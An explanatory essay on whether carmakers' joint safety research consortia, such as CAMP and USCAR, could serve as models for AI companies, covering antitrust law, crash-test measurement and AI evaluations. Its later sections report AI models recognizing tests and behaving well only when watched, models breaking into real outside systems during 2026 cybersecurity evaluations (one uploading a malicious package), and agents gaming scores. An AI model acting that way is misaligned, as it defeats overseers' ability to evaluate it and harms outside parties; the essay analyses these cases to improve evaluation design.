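# Where automotive safety research consortia fail as models for joint AI safety research

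## What carmakers research together, and why AI companies might copy them

A research consortium is a lasting arrangement in which competing firms fund and carry out research together. Carmakers in the United States have run such consortia for more than thirty years. Ford and General Motors founded the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in 1995 to research systems that prevent crashes, such as automatic braking. The United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR), the Detroit carmakers' consortium, dates from 1992 and covers most of the car, from batteries to crash-test dummies. Both do only precompetitive research, which produces results that all the partners use and do not compete on. A typical example is a method for testing brakes, which companies can share while still competing to sell their own brakes.

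Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have reason to want similar joint research. A technique that stops one company's model from helping a user build a weapon would probably be useful to all of them. But they are few and compete hard, and antitrust law makes them wary of working together. Carmakers are also few and compete under the same law, yet they have researched safety together for decades, so AI companies might be able to do the same.

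### The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership

CAMP mostly does administrative work, managing the agreement with the government and coordinating the projects, while the companies in each project do the research. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *IVI Governance Structure* (1999) sets out the rules for CAMP's largest early program. It is a plan for the Intelligent Vehicle Initiative, a federal effort to get crash-avoidance technology into cars. The research had to be precompetitive, and the department expected it to be "within 5-10 years of deployment," which is soon enough to interest car designers but too far off for any company's next model year to depend on the result. Any vehicle manufacturer with a World Manufacturer Identifier, the code at the start of every vehicle identification number, could join if it contributed substantial money.

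In practice each company joined only the projects it cared about. *Annual Report of the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership* (Deering, 2002) described three projects under a single agreement, to run for 42 months from April 2001 at a total cost of $20,960,846. The government paid 65% and the companies paid 35%, or about $7.3 million. If the six companies had divided their share evenly, each would have paid roughly $350,000 a year, which is very little for a carmaker. A year later, *Second Annual Report of the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership* (Shulman and Deering, 2004) reported a fourth project, two more carmakers and a total cost of $25,185,882.

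| Project | Companies | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver Workload Metrics | Ford, GM, Nissan, Toyota | Procedures for measuring how much a dashboard task distracts a driver |
| Enhanced Digital Maps | DaimlerChrysler, Ford, GM, Toyota, the map supplier Navigation Technologies | Requirements for map suppliers, and demonstrator cars |
| Forward Collision Warning Requirements | Ford, GM | Recommendations on when and how a car should warn its driver |
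| Vehicle Safety Communications | BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Ford, GM, Nissan, Toyota, Volkswagen | Requirements for radio links between cars and with the roadside |

None of these results is something a customer can buy. The map project came closest. Its members picked applications such as stop-sign and curve-speed warnings, chose test areas in southeast Michigan and Palo Alto, and planned to build cars that demonstrated the warnings. They meant the final result to be advice to map suppliers about which details to add and how accurate to make them. The consortium also handled administrative work for its members. Precise positioning needed inertial sensors that the government controls as defense technology, so CAMP registered with the State Department and ran a training session on export rules for the participants.

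Later work followed the same pattern. *Collaborative Efforts*, a page from Ford's safety reporting, describes a project on automatic braking that finished in 2010. Ford, GM and Mercedes worked with two suppliers, Continental and Delphi, and with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. They produced minimum performance requirements and objective test procedures. The project left each company to design its own braking system to meet the requirements.

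### The United States Council for Automotive Research

USCAR has a more restricted membership and a broader research scope. It is wholly owned by Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler. Other carmakers cannot become members just by paying, though some help fund particular projects. WardsAuto, a trade publication, called it "an exclusive club" and traced its activities back to 1988, four years before the companies formalized the arrangement. At that time, the three companies' research vice presidents effectively acted as its board. USCAR describes its purpose as "the legal collaboration of its Members," which suggests that its founders had to worry about whether working together was legal.

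According to USCAR's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), about ten staff members support some 50 teams, which include more than 500 people from the companies and their partners. The teams look for common interests and produce results that each member can apply independently, which is a good short definition of precompetitive research. The three owners, the federal government, suppliers and sometimes other carmakers fund the work. In 2024 the average member contributed about $2.2 million in cash, while total spending was $18.4 million. Most of the gap reflects battery research, for which the Department of Energy pays the larger part.

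Safety is a small part of USCAR's work. Six of its 80 projects in 2025 were safety projects, and they took about $0.5 million of the $10.3 million that USCAR and its partners spent that year. In 2024, safety projects took about $0.1 million. USCAR is mainly evidence that rivals can research engines, batteries and materials together. CAMP is the better precedent for joint safety research.

Still, USCAR's safety teams show why carmakers do research together. Its Occupant Safety Research Partnership works on crash-test dummies, including WorldSID, a side-impact dummy whose development it started. The partnership spent part of 2011 and 2012 checking whether BioRID, a rear-impact dummy, gave consistent readings when a test was repeated. Ford explains that if it did not, every member would have to run more tests and build in larger margins to be sure of passing a future regulation. All three member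 companies faced this problem, and none could gain an advantage by solving it alone.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute that underlies American antitrust law, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, that would cover almost any agreement between competitors, so courts have settled on two main ways of judging such agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains both for readers in the AI industry.

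Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without weighing any benefits, because agreements of that type so rarely have any. Price fixing is the standard example. Dividing up customers or territories is also per se illegal, and output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, release or develop less, or to do so later, ordinarily are too. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits to competition. The test is therefore not simply whether the agreement made people safer.

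The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general all enforce antitrust law, but private parties bring most of the suits. A private plaintiff who wins can normally collect treble damages, which are three times the actual loss. Even a small chance of owing treble damages can outweigh a modest benefit from joining a research project.

Congress tried to remove that fear in 1984 with a statute on joint research, which it extended in 1993 and renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason in cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. If the partners notify the Department of Justice and the FTC, they are liable for actual rather than treble damages. The venture may also recover its legal fees if it is sued and wins.

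The Act defines a qualifying venture broadly, to include systematic experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Its limits matter more for AI than its protections do. It does not cover agreements to divide a market or to restrict how a member markets or supplies its products. It also does not cover exchanging information on prices, costs or sales that the research does not reasonably require. Agreements outside the Act are not automatically illegal, but the ordinary law applies to them, including the per se rule and treble damages. Ventures covered by the Act are not immune either, since a court can still find that they harmed competition on balance.

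Carmakers have routinely used the Act. General Motors first notified the agencies of the Occupant Safety Research Partnership in July 1992. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1997) records that GM later widened the filing to include "smart" air bags, including field research on how people actually sit in cars that have air bags. CAMP's communications projects also filed, under a series of numbered consortia. Two Federal Register notices of the same title (2014) cover the fourth and fifth, and another Federal Register notice (2017) covers the seventh. The filings need little detail. The notice for the fifth consortium lists eight companies and describes their plans in one sentence, about gaining "further knowledge and understanding" of connected vehicles. Publishing a notice discloses the venture and triggers the limit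 on damages, but it does not mean the venture has been approved, and whether the venture is lawful stays open until someone brings a case.

### Whether the Act would cover AI safety research

AI safety research includes several kinds of work. Some researchers study how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or to tell the truth when a lie would get it a better score. Some write evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Others build monitors and filters, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block what looks harmful. Still others study the numbers inside a model to try to work out why it gave a particular answer.

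Amanda Askell and colleagues argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that rivals should share some of this work. They proposed joint work on verification, common benchmarks, shared safety datasets and defenses against synthetic media. They said the work must comply with antitrust law but did not elaborate.

Felstead is fairly optimistic about the legal question. Joint design of red-teaming protocols (red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) would probably qualify under the NCRPA, and so would the exchange of benchmarks for measuring how robust a model is. Felstead bases the first point partly on a clause about the "experimental production and testing of models." This reading is sensible even though the drafters presumably had physical models in mind, because testing an AI system is an experiment in the ordinary sense of the word.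 Felstead thinks a joint pause in development, however, would fall under the Act's exclusions and might well count as an output restriction, and suggests that Congress write a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.

Writers in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, doubt that the Act is much use even for research. Its rule-of-reason guarantee protects people who make or perform a contract to carry out a joint venture, and they argue that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving AI research. They conclude that notification "will generally not be available." Felstead also notices the contract requirement but treats it as a limitation to work around. The disagreement seems to be more about working habits than about law. Carmakers covered three and a half years of work with one contract, and nothing obvious stops two AI companies from doing the same for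 a defined program of evaluations. Such a contract could not easily cover informal help, such as a researcher calling a counterpart at another company about alarming results from the night before.

The antitrust agencies now give companies less guidance on collaboration. In 2000 the Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, with "safety zones" for ventures they would presume lawful. Joint research qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that frontier developers could have met conditions like that, because there are so few of them. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* urged them to include a safe harbor for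 work on AI safety and security. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead concedes that most safety collaborations would probably survive a legal challenge but argues that uncertainty still deters companies.

### The argument by analogy

Nobody appears to have argued in print that AI companies should copy CAMP or USCAR. Felstead's case for the NCRPA is the nearest relative, since it rests on the same statute the carmakers used, but it does not discuss carmakers. Other writers looking for models have gone elsewhere. An article in Lawfare proposes an AI benchmarking consortium modeled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars on behalf of insurers. That is an automotive precedent, though one in which outsiders examine the product. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) points to the bodies that oversee American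 stockbrokers and the reliability of the electric grid, both of which exist to set and enforce standards. What follows is therefore a reconstruction of an argument that many people would find natural:

1. Carmakers are rivals, and they have researched safety together.
2. Antitrust law tolerated this, and cars became safer because of it.
3. Frontier developers resemble carmakers in the respects that made the arrangement work.
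4. So frontier developers can research safety together too.

The first premise is secure, with the reservation that the carmakers' joint safety work was cheap and, at USCAR, marginal.

The case for copying carmakers rests partly on two claims, that antitrust agencies tolerate joint safety research and that the research makes cars safer. Carmakers notified the agencies of their safety ventures over a period of 25 years, and neither CAMP nor USCAR appears to have faced an antitrust suit over them. That is decent evidence of tolerance, though weaker than a ruling, and the industry's joint work on smog control did end up in court. On safety, NHTSA reports that automatic emergency braking was associated with 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, a finding from a data partnership between the agency and carmakers. CAMP helped write test procedures for such systems, so joint research helped, but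 by an unknown amount. The companies and their suppliers built the brakes, and nobody can say how much of the reduction would have occurred if each company had written its own tests.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is hard to judge as stated because "the respects that made the arrangement work" is so vague. Five features of the carmakers' situation seem to have mattered.

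Carmakers can research safety together partly because they can agree on tests. Engineers from different firms may argue over how hard a car should brake, but they can measure its stopping distance the same way and recognize that a crash-test dummy is faulty if it gives different readings for the same impact. This agreement lets the firms divide up the work and trust each other's results.

Engineers can also study a seat belt, an air bag or a warning light separately from the rest of the car, so companies could pool what they knew about restraints without revealing much about engines.

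What CAMP and the safety teams produced also had little commercial value. Hardly anyone chooses a car because of how its maker measured driver distraction. If a shared result had won customers, the company that found it would have had a reason to keep it to itself, and a court would have had a reason to ask how sharing it affected competition.

Slow product cycles also helped. The map project sorted its applications by whether they might reach customers one, five or ten years after the project ended. When a national driving simulator was not ready for CAMP's tests, the team postponed two studies by about six months. With timelines this long, such a delay is a minor problem, and a rival who learns something a few months late loses very little.

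Finally, a regulator, NHTSA, helped pay for the work and received briefings on it. Its staff also took part in the pilot tests of driver workload in autumn 2002 and criticized the equipment and procedures. After the pilot exposed basic flaws in the design, CAMP stopped testing on October 23, reworked the method over the winter, and began again in March.

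## Crash tests and AI evaluations

Carmakers could divide safety research among themselves because each company trusted the others' measurements. Joint AI safety research would need the same trust in evaluations of AI models. A test that rivals can share must be repeatable, so that the same product gets nearly the same result next week or in another laboratory. It must be the same for every maker, so that results are comparable. Products with better scores must cause less real harm, and a company must not be able to raise its score easily without making its product safer.

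No car test fully has all of these properties, but engineers have measured how far the main tests fall short and have usually been able to settle arguments about them by running more tests.

### Crash dummies and the head injury criterion

A crash dummy is a measuring instrument with the size and weight of a person. Sensors inside it record how sharply the head slows down, how far the ribs bend and how much force reaches the pelvis, and engineers turn the recordings into injury scores. The score for the head is the head injury criterion (HIC):

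HIC = max over (t₁, t₂) of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Times are in seconds, and acceleration is in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. A computer calculates the score for every pair of moments in the crash, up to a maximum time apart, and keeps the highest. Because acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, doubling it multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles the score.

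The calculation is simplest for a head that slows at a constant rate for 15 milliseconds. At 60 g the score is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. At 80 g it is about 859. The federal standard for frontal crashes (NHTSA 2016) allows a maximum score of 700 over intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. That limit corresponds to about 74 g, so the 60 g impact passes and the 80 g impact fails.

That line is partly a matter of choice. For some vehicles, the same standard uses intervals of up to 36 milliseconds and a limit of 1,000. A head that slowed at a constant 60 g for 36 milliseconds would score about 1,004 and fail, but the same blow would score about 418 and pass under the 15-millisecond rule. Rival engineers can tolerate this kind of disagreement because they can calculate both scores from one recording.

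For a long time the federal side-impact test used only a dummy the size of an average man. In 1994 USCAR's Occupant Safety Research Partnership and First Technology Safety Systems, a dummy manufacturer, began work on a smaller one, the SID-IIs (for small, second-generation side impact dummy). It has the build of a woman smaller than about 95 percent of American women. *Technical Specifications of the SID-IIs Dummy* (1995) gives its mass as 43.5 kilograms, roughly that of a 12- or 13-year-old, and lists more than 100 data channels. Ford led the work, partly to reconcile the government's and the industry's different dummy standards, according to Just Auto's *Ford takes the lead in designing a smarter dummy*.

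Crash records led to the choice of a small woman. In side crashes between 1990 and 2001, small people had a larger share of head, abdominal and pelvic injuries than medium-sized people, and a smaller share of chest injuries. A car that protected an average man well might therefore protect a small woman poorly. These findings come from NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; SID–IIs Side Impact Crash Test Dummy* (2006), the rule that made the dummy an official test instrument.

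That rule also shows how engineers measure repeatability. They hit the same dummy the same way several times and, for each measurement, divide the standard deviation by the average. A result below 5 percent is excellent and one above 10 percent is unacceptable. For differences between dummies of the same design, NHTSA starts to worry about the manufacturing at 15 percent. Carmakers and suppliers complained that the agency had at first tested only two dummies, so it tested four at two facilities and analyzed 394 impacts. In the repeated tests on two of the dummies, the readings varied by 0.3 to 5.4 percent.

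A crash-test dummy can give consistent results without responding like a person. Engineers compare its responses with those of human cadavers in similar impacts and rate the match from 0 to 10. The SID-IIs version that NHTSA adopted scored 6.2 (fair), while the older dummy in the federal side-impact test scored 2.3 (unacceptable). Yet NHTSA wrote that the older dummy had performed well in its standards and had helped to bring life-saving equipment into cars. This suggests that crude AI evaluations can be useful too. A crude dummy has the advantage, however, that its faults stay the same from one test to the next, so engineers can learn them and allow for them.

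The carmakers and the regulator, NHTSA, argued about the SID-IIs dummy. NHTSA's engineers had seen its ribs slip out of their guides and damage the sensors, so the agency proposed a new guide to hold them in place. The carmakers' trade association replied that the damage came from a badly set-up test, in which a rigid plate imitating an armrest stuck out by 100 millimeters, the setting for a much larger dummy. Industry and insurance researchers had exposed SID-IIs dummies to 241 impacts and found damage after 21 of them, with signs of ribs catching in only three. The new guides also made the ribs stiffer and less humanlike. NHTSA then ran more than 24 vehicle crash tests without them, found no structural problems and dropped them. Neither side won outright, as the adopted version scored only slightly better on the cadaver scale than the version with the new guides (6.2 against 6.1) and worse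 than the industry's earlier design (6.8). The argument ended after two years because both sides accepted that crashing more dummies would settle it.

### CAMP's collision-warning experiments

Crash test dummies measure what a crash does to a body, but CAMP's first project dealt with the seconds before a crash, which are harder to test because they involve the driver. From 1996 to 1999, Ford and General Motors worked on forward collision warnings, which alert drivers who are about to hit the vehicle in front. NHTSA's *Development and Validation of Functional Definitions and Evaluation Procedures* (1999), the project's final report, counted more than 1.8 million rear-end crashes in the United States in 1996, with about 2,000 deaths. Inattention was the main cause of the crashes.

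The engineers had to decide when the warning should sound. The driver cannot stop if it sounds too late, and learns to ignore it if it often sounds when there seems to be nothing to worry about. The team wanted it to behave like an "ever-vigilant passenger," who speaks up only when alarmed. To do this, they needed to know when ordinary people brake, but nearly all the existing data came from driving simulators, where drivers are in no danger.

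CAMP built a target that drivers could safely hit, a molded copy of the rear half of a passenger car mounted on an impact-absorbing trailer. Another vehicle towed the trailer on a collapsible beam. The target could withstand impacts at speed differences of up to 10 miles per hour without lasting damage. An experimenter with a second brake pedal rode with each driver. Review committees at General Motors and NHTSA had to approve each experiment before it started.

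In the first study, 108 drivers with no warning system approached this target at 30 to 60 miles per hour and braked at the last moment they thought safe. A third were young, a third middle-aged and a third older, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The target was either standing still or braking at up to 0.39 g, and the experimenters told drivers to brake normally in some trials and hard in others. More than 3,800 trials showed that drivers judged the moment by how hard they would have to brake, whereas designers of earlier warnings had assumed they judged it by the time left before impact. Age and sex made little difference.

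Three further studies added the warnings and measured how quickly people reacted. In the most telling trial, a surprise test, the driver followed the target at about 30 miles per hour while the experimenter made conversation, asked questions or had the driver look for a dashboard light that did not exist. The target then braked at about 0.37 g without showing brake lights. In two of the three studies, the drivers did not know that the car had a warning system. Of 108 drivers, 104 avoided hitting the target.

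The rule that came out of this work has two parts. The first estimates how hard drivers want to brake, in g, from the situation:

braking = −0.165 + 0.685 × (braking of the vehicle ahead) + 0.080 (only if the vehicle ahead is moving) − 0.00877 × (difference in speed, in meters per second)

The braking level is negative because the car is slowing down. The second part is the driver's reaction time, which CAMP set at 1.18 seconds, long enough for 85 percent of the surprised drivers. The system calculates the distance the car needs to stop at the estimated braking level and adds the distance it covers during the reaction time.

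For a car that approaches a parked vehicle at 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 meters per second, the formula gives a braking rate of about 0.28 g. The car needs about 32 meters to stop and covers 16 more while the driver reacts, so the warning should sound about 48 meters away, ignoring small delays in the equipment. CAMP accepted any warning between about 53 and 41 meters, however a company produced it. The earlier limit assumes a longer reaction time of 1.52 seconds, and the later limit assumes the hardest braking that most drivers managed.

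CAMP then turned the rule into 26 track tests. Seventeen simulate situations that call for a warning, such as a stopped car on a curve, a motorcycle between two trucks, or fog. A system fails if it warns too late in any of them. The other nine simulate harmless situations, such as overhead signs, guardrails and slow cars in the next lane, and a system fails if it sounds too many alarms. These nine tests make the standard hard to game, because without them a company could pass by warning constantly. CAMP also closed a less obvious loophole by requiring testers to use the setting that warns latest if drivers can adjust the timing.

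The engineers tried five of the 26 tests, choosing those they expected to be hardest to run. They used commercially available radar and laser systems at two proving grounds and recorded more than 100 trials. Running all 26 would take two to four weeks. The project left each company to design its own sensors because the report treated component design as outside precompetitive research. The driver experiments were limited to clear daylight on a straight, dry, level road, and the warning system received perfect information about the vehicle ahead by radio. The report did not guarantee that any existing system could pass.

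### Checking the tests against real crashes

A system that does well on a proving ground may still perform poorly on the highway. Carmakers and NHTSA now check performance on the road through the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a voluntary data pool they formed in 2018 and modeled on an aviation safety program. Thirteen carmakers that together sell about 90 percent of new vehicles in the United States have contributed data.

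PARTS exists because no company can answer the question alone. A carmaker knows which of its cars have automatic braking but has data only on its own cars' crashes, while police reports cover all carmakers but often don't record the equipment. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* explains how PARTS combines these data without giving one carmaker's data to another. Each company sends its vehicle data to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. MITRE links the data to police reports, analyzes the combined data and returns only aggregate, anonymous results, which each company can compare with its own record. The federal government pays for all of this work. NHTSA co-chairs the governing board but has one vote like every other member, and the board acts only by consensus.

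For a study published in January 2025, NHTSA supplied data on 21.1 million police-reported crashes, and carmakers supplied data on about 98 million vehicles, covering 168 models from 2015 to 2023. MITRE linked the two datasets, which gave it a sample of more than 2.1 million crash-involved vehicles. Besides the 49 percent fall in front-to-rear crashes, the latest results include injuries: automatic braking was associated with a 55 percent fall in front-to-rear crashes that caused a moderate or worse injury, and close to 60 percent for newer models. MITRE also estimated the fall in all front-to-rear crashes using the distances that individual vehicles had traveled, and got 50 percent, compared with 48 percent from the usual method.

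These are associations, and drivers of newer cars may differ in ways that the analysis misses, but two methods agree, which makes a large effect hard to doubt. The effect was smaller for automatic braking that detects pedestrians, which was associated with only 9 percent fewer frontal crashes into people outside vehicles. A company would have trouble finding this result on its own. The main weakness is delay. CAMP's project on automatic braking finished in 2010, and the large study came 15 years later, after NHTSA had written the technology into a federal rule.

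### Repeating and comparing AI evaluations

An AI evaluation ought to be easier to repeat than a crash test. A crash destroys the car, while a developer can copy a model exactly and give it the same question a thousand times. The answers differ because models generate text partly at random, but averaging the results corrects for this.

A model's score also depends on the instructions it gets, the tools it can use, how many attempts it has and how much computing time the tester will pay for. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release can get a low score for a dangerous skill by trying less hard to bring it out. Crash rules deal with this kind of problem by specifying test conditions in detail. The frontal standard, for example, sets tolerances of 2 degrees for the angle of a dummy's torso and 5 degrees for its legs. Frontier developers have no common rule about how hard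 to try to bring out a dangerous skill, and even when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each used its own evaluations.

The closest thing to a common scale is the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models from many companies. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. It shares some strengths of the head injury criterion, since it is one clearly defined number that applies to every company's models.

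Unfortunately, AI models keep becoming too capable for the tests used to measure them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, tasks eight times too long for today's best models will be at the level of the best models in under 11 months. Today's models already usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, so comparing them with humans is less informative than it used to be. They are also getting better at work that testers find hard to score at all. Crash-test engineers, by contrast, could spend 12 years refining the SID-IIs dummy, from 1994 to the federal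 rule in 2006, because the human ribs it represents did not change in that time.

Paying for evaluations together still makes sense, because long tasks are expensive to write and every frontier developer needs them. But sharing them creates a problem that carmakers hardly face. CAMP could publish its 26 track tests because the practical way to pass them is to build a good warning system. A developer that has seen the questions in an AI evaluation can train its model on the answers, perhaps by accident, and learn nothing about how the model handles new questions. A consortium would probably need an outside organization to hold the questions, run the tests and report the results. MITRE already does something close to this for carmakers.

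Linking AI evaluations to real harm is even harder. A data pool like PARTS could work for frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, if companies shared records of how people use their models. It would not help with the harms that worry safety researchers most. There is no equivalent of the 21 million crashes in PARTS to show whether a model with a low score on a biological weapons test is less likely to help someone build one. Testers in that field have to work out which skills a weapon-builder would need and test models for them.

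### Cars and models that recognize a test

Companies can cheat on physical tests too, and the best-known case is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the carmaker of installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. Software in the engine computer used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

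The official test was repeatable, was the same for every maker and measured a pollutant that harms people. It failed only because cars could detect when they were being tested. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between test and road emissions by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Something similar could happen in crash testing, for an innocent reason. Some air bag systems sense whether a person is in the seat and do not recognize a dummy, so the bag would not deploy in the test. The frontal standard requires the manufacturer to give NHTSA the information and equipment to bypass the sensor. The testers know about the sensor and bypass it, so the restraints work as if people were sitting there.

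AI developers face a version of this problem that they did not plan and cannot easily remove. Since 2025, the reports they publish with new models, called system cards, have described models writing in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. This matters most for evaluations of honesty or obedience. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its score is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Developers have tried to suppress the suspicion by damping the internal patterns that seem to accompany it, and in some cases the model then behaved worse.

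A model that calls a scenario artificial may behave the same way when it finds the scenario convincing. Many evaluations are artificial, and a capable reader would notice. But a model's ability to recognize tests is harder to investigate than Volkswagen's defeat device. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the device, so investigators could find the code and question the people responsible. A model's ability to recognize a test comes from training on huge amounts of text, some of it about testing AI, and the developer may not know whether it affects the model's behavior. On-road testing also has no easy equivalent for AI, since it would mean watching what models do for real users, which raises privacy problems, and waiting for the rare cases that matter.

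### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The opposite mistake occurred in the summer of 2026, when models took the real world for a test. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

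In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though the company found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

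The models don't deserve all the blame, since the testers gave them false information about where they were. But the episode illustrates an awkward choice for designers of these evaluations. If the model thinks the test is a simulation, it may do things it would never do in reality, and the result exaggerates the danger. If the test is convincingly realistic, the testers need very good barriers around it, because a model that misbehaves may do real damage.

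CAMP had the same problem in a simpler form. It wanted drivers to believe that they might hit a car, and it made the collision safe with a soft target and a second brake. Safeguards of that kind are probably the best thing for AI developers to copy. Every frontier developer needs a secure place to test its models' hacking skills, and at least three have failed to build one. A shared design for these test environments, with shared checks that the internet connection is off, would be precompetitive research in the carmakers' sense, because customers do not choose a chatbot for the quality of its test environment.

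### Failures that researchers can and cannot score

A consortium must also decide what to study. CAMP's members could do this because each project promised a definite product, such as a test procedure, and they could tell at the end whether they had it. Much AI safety research is less definite. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares judgments on 92 pairs of safety research proposals. It estimates that a human expert would choose the proposal that experts had labeled better about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best AI model scored 60 percent. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), and two scored near chance and one below it.

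A committee could work with an agreement rate of 77 percent, which is respectable for a question of taste, but an expert would still back the other proposal in nearly one pair out of four. Rivals who disagree that often about which work is worth doing will have trouble telling an honest difference of opinion from a company steering the consortium toward its own plans. The carmakers' dispute over the SID-IIs ribs could have gone the same way if the two sides had not had a dummy on which to run impact tests.

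AI agents can reduce some alignment failures once researchers can measure them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

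This is the strongest evidence that the carmakers' way of working could suit AI. It suggests that for some kinds of bad behavior, the main thing missing is a good measurement, and that solutions follow quickly once one exists. CAMP and the dummy builders spent most of their effort on measurements and left the solutions to individual companies. AI companies could likewise work jointly to define what counts as deception in a given setting and to build and check the test for it, then compete, or let their AI agents compete, to lower the score.

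The models in the study were small, and a method that works on them may not work on a frontier model that is better at recognizing tests. Agents that work to lower a score will also find any way of lowering it that the test allows, including ways that leave the deception in place. CAMP faced a mild form of this problem when it realized that a system could pass every crash test by warning all the time, and it added nine tests to prevent that. CAMP could list the false alarms that matter by driving around southeastern Michigan with the equipment switched on, but nobody yet has a comparable list of the ways a capable model might appear honest when it isn't.

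## Whether the safety part can be separated from the product

CAMP's engineers could write tests for a collision warning without asking how Ford or General Motors built an engine, because the warning system was a separable component, meaning a part that a company can add, remove or exchange without redesigning the rest of the product. Partners studying a separable component can sign an agreement that covers only that component, tell their engineers what they may discuss, and keep everything else secret. A separable component also makes it easier to follow the NCRPA's limits on exchanging business information, because a lawyer can work out what a project on seat belts requires much more easily than what a project on better cars requires.

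### Seat belts, air bags and shared sensors

A seat belt is among the easiest car parts to separate from the rest of the car. It attaches at a few anchor points, and an engineer who knows their location and strength needs to know little else about the vehicle. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent, and they fitted the belt to cars of quite different designs. A crash-test dummy is even easier to share because it is not part of the car. A warning system needs some information from the car, such as its speed, but it does not steer or brake, so CAMP could let each company design its own.

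Air bags are harder to separate from the car. The bag has to fill within a few hundredths of a second and be ready when the person reaches it. That moment depends on how the front of the car crumples, how far the belt lets the body move and how close the seat is to the steering wheel, so a bag tuned for one car may protect people badly in another. USCAR's three members could still share their field research on how people sit, because each could use it in tuning its own bags.

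In modern cars, one camera and one radar often serve automatic braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front. Software that recognizes a pedestrian sooner makes the braking safer and also improves features that customers pay extra for. Rivals can still agree on a test of whether the car stops in time, as CAMP's members did for automatic braking. Sharing the software that passes the test would be much harder, because it would also give away what runs the paid features.

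### Why training changes the whole model

A language model's behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn a prompt into text. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, answer questions well and refuse dangerous requests. Much of the safety training therefore happens in the same stage as the training that makes the model useful, and it works in the same way:

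1. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a request for help with making a poison, and the model writes an answer.
2. The developer scores the answer, by comparing it with a good example or by using ratings based on human feedback.
3. A standard calculation works out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would have improved the score or worsened it, and by how much.
4. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves the score.
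5. The program repeats this for a great many prompts.

The fourth step follows a simple rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Training adjusts each weight according to its slope, the rate at which the model's error grows as that weight rises. The slope is rarely exactly zero, because most weights contribute a little to most answers, so nearly all of them move. Nothing in this rule keeps refusals in one place. To teach a refusal, the program adjusts the same weights that the model uses for grammar, chemistry and computer code.

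Researchers can check this by comparing a model before and after post-training. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) did so in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* for an open model with 14 billion weights. About 98 percent of the weights had changed, whether the model had learned from worked solutions or from rewards for correct answers. Even in the normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, more than half had changed. The study was of mathematical reasoning, so the result carries over to safety training only by analogy. The count is also crude, since it treats small and large changes alike.

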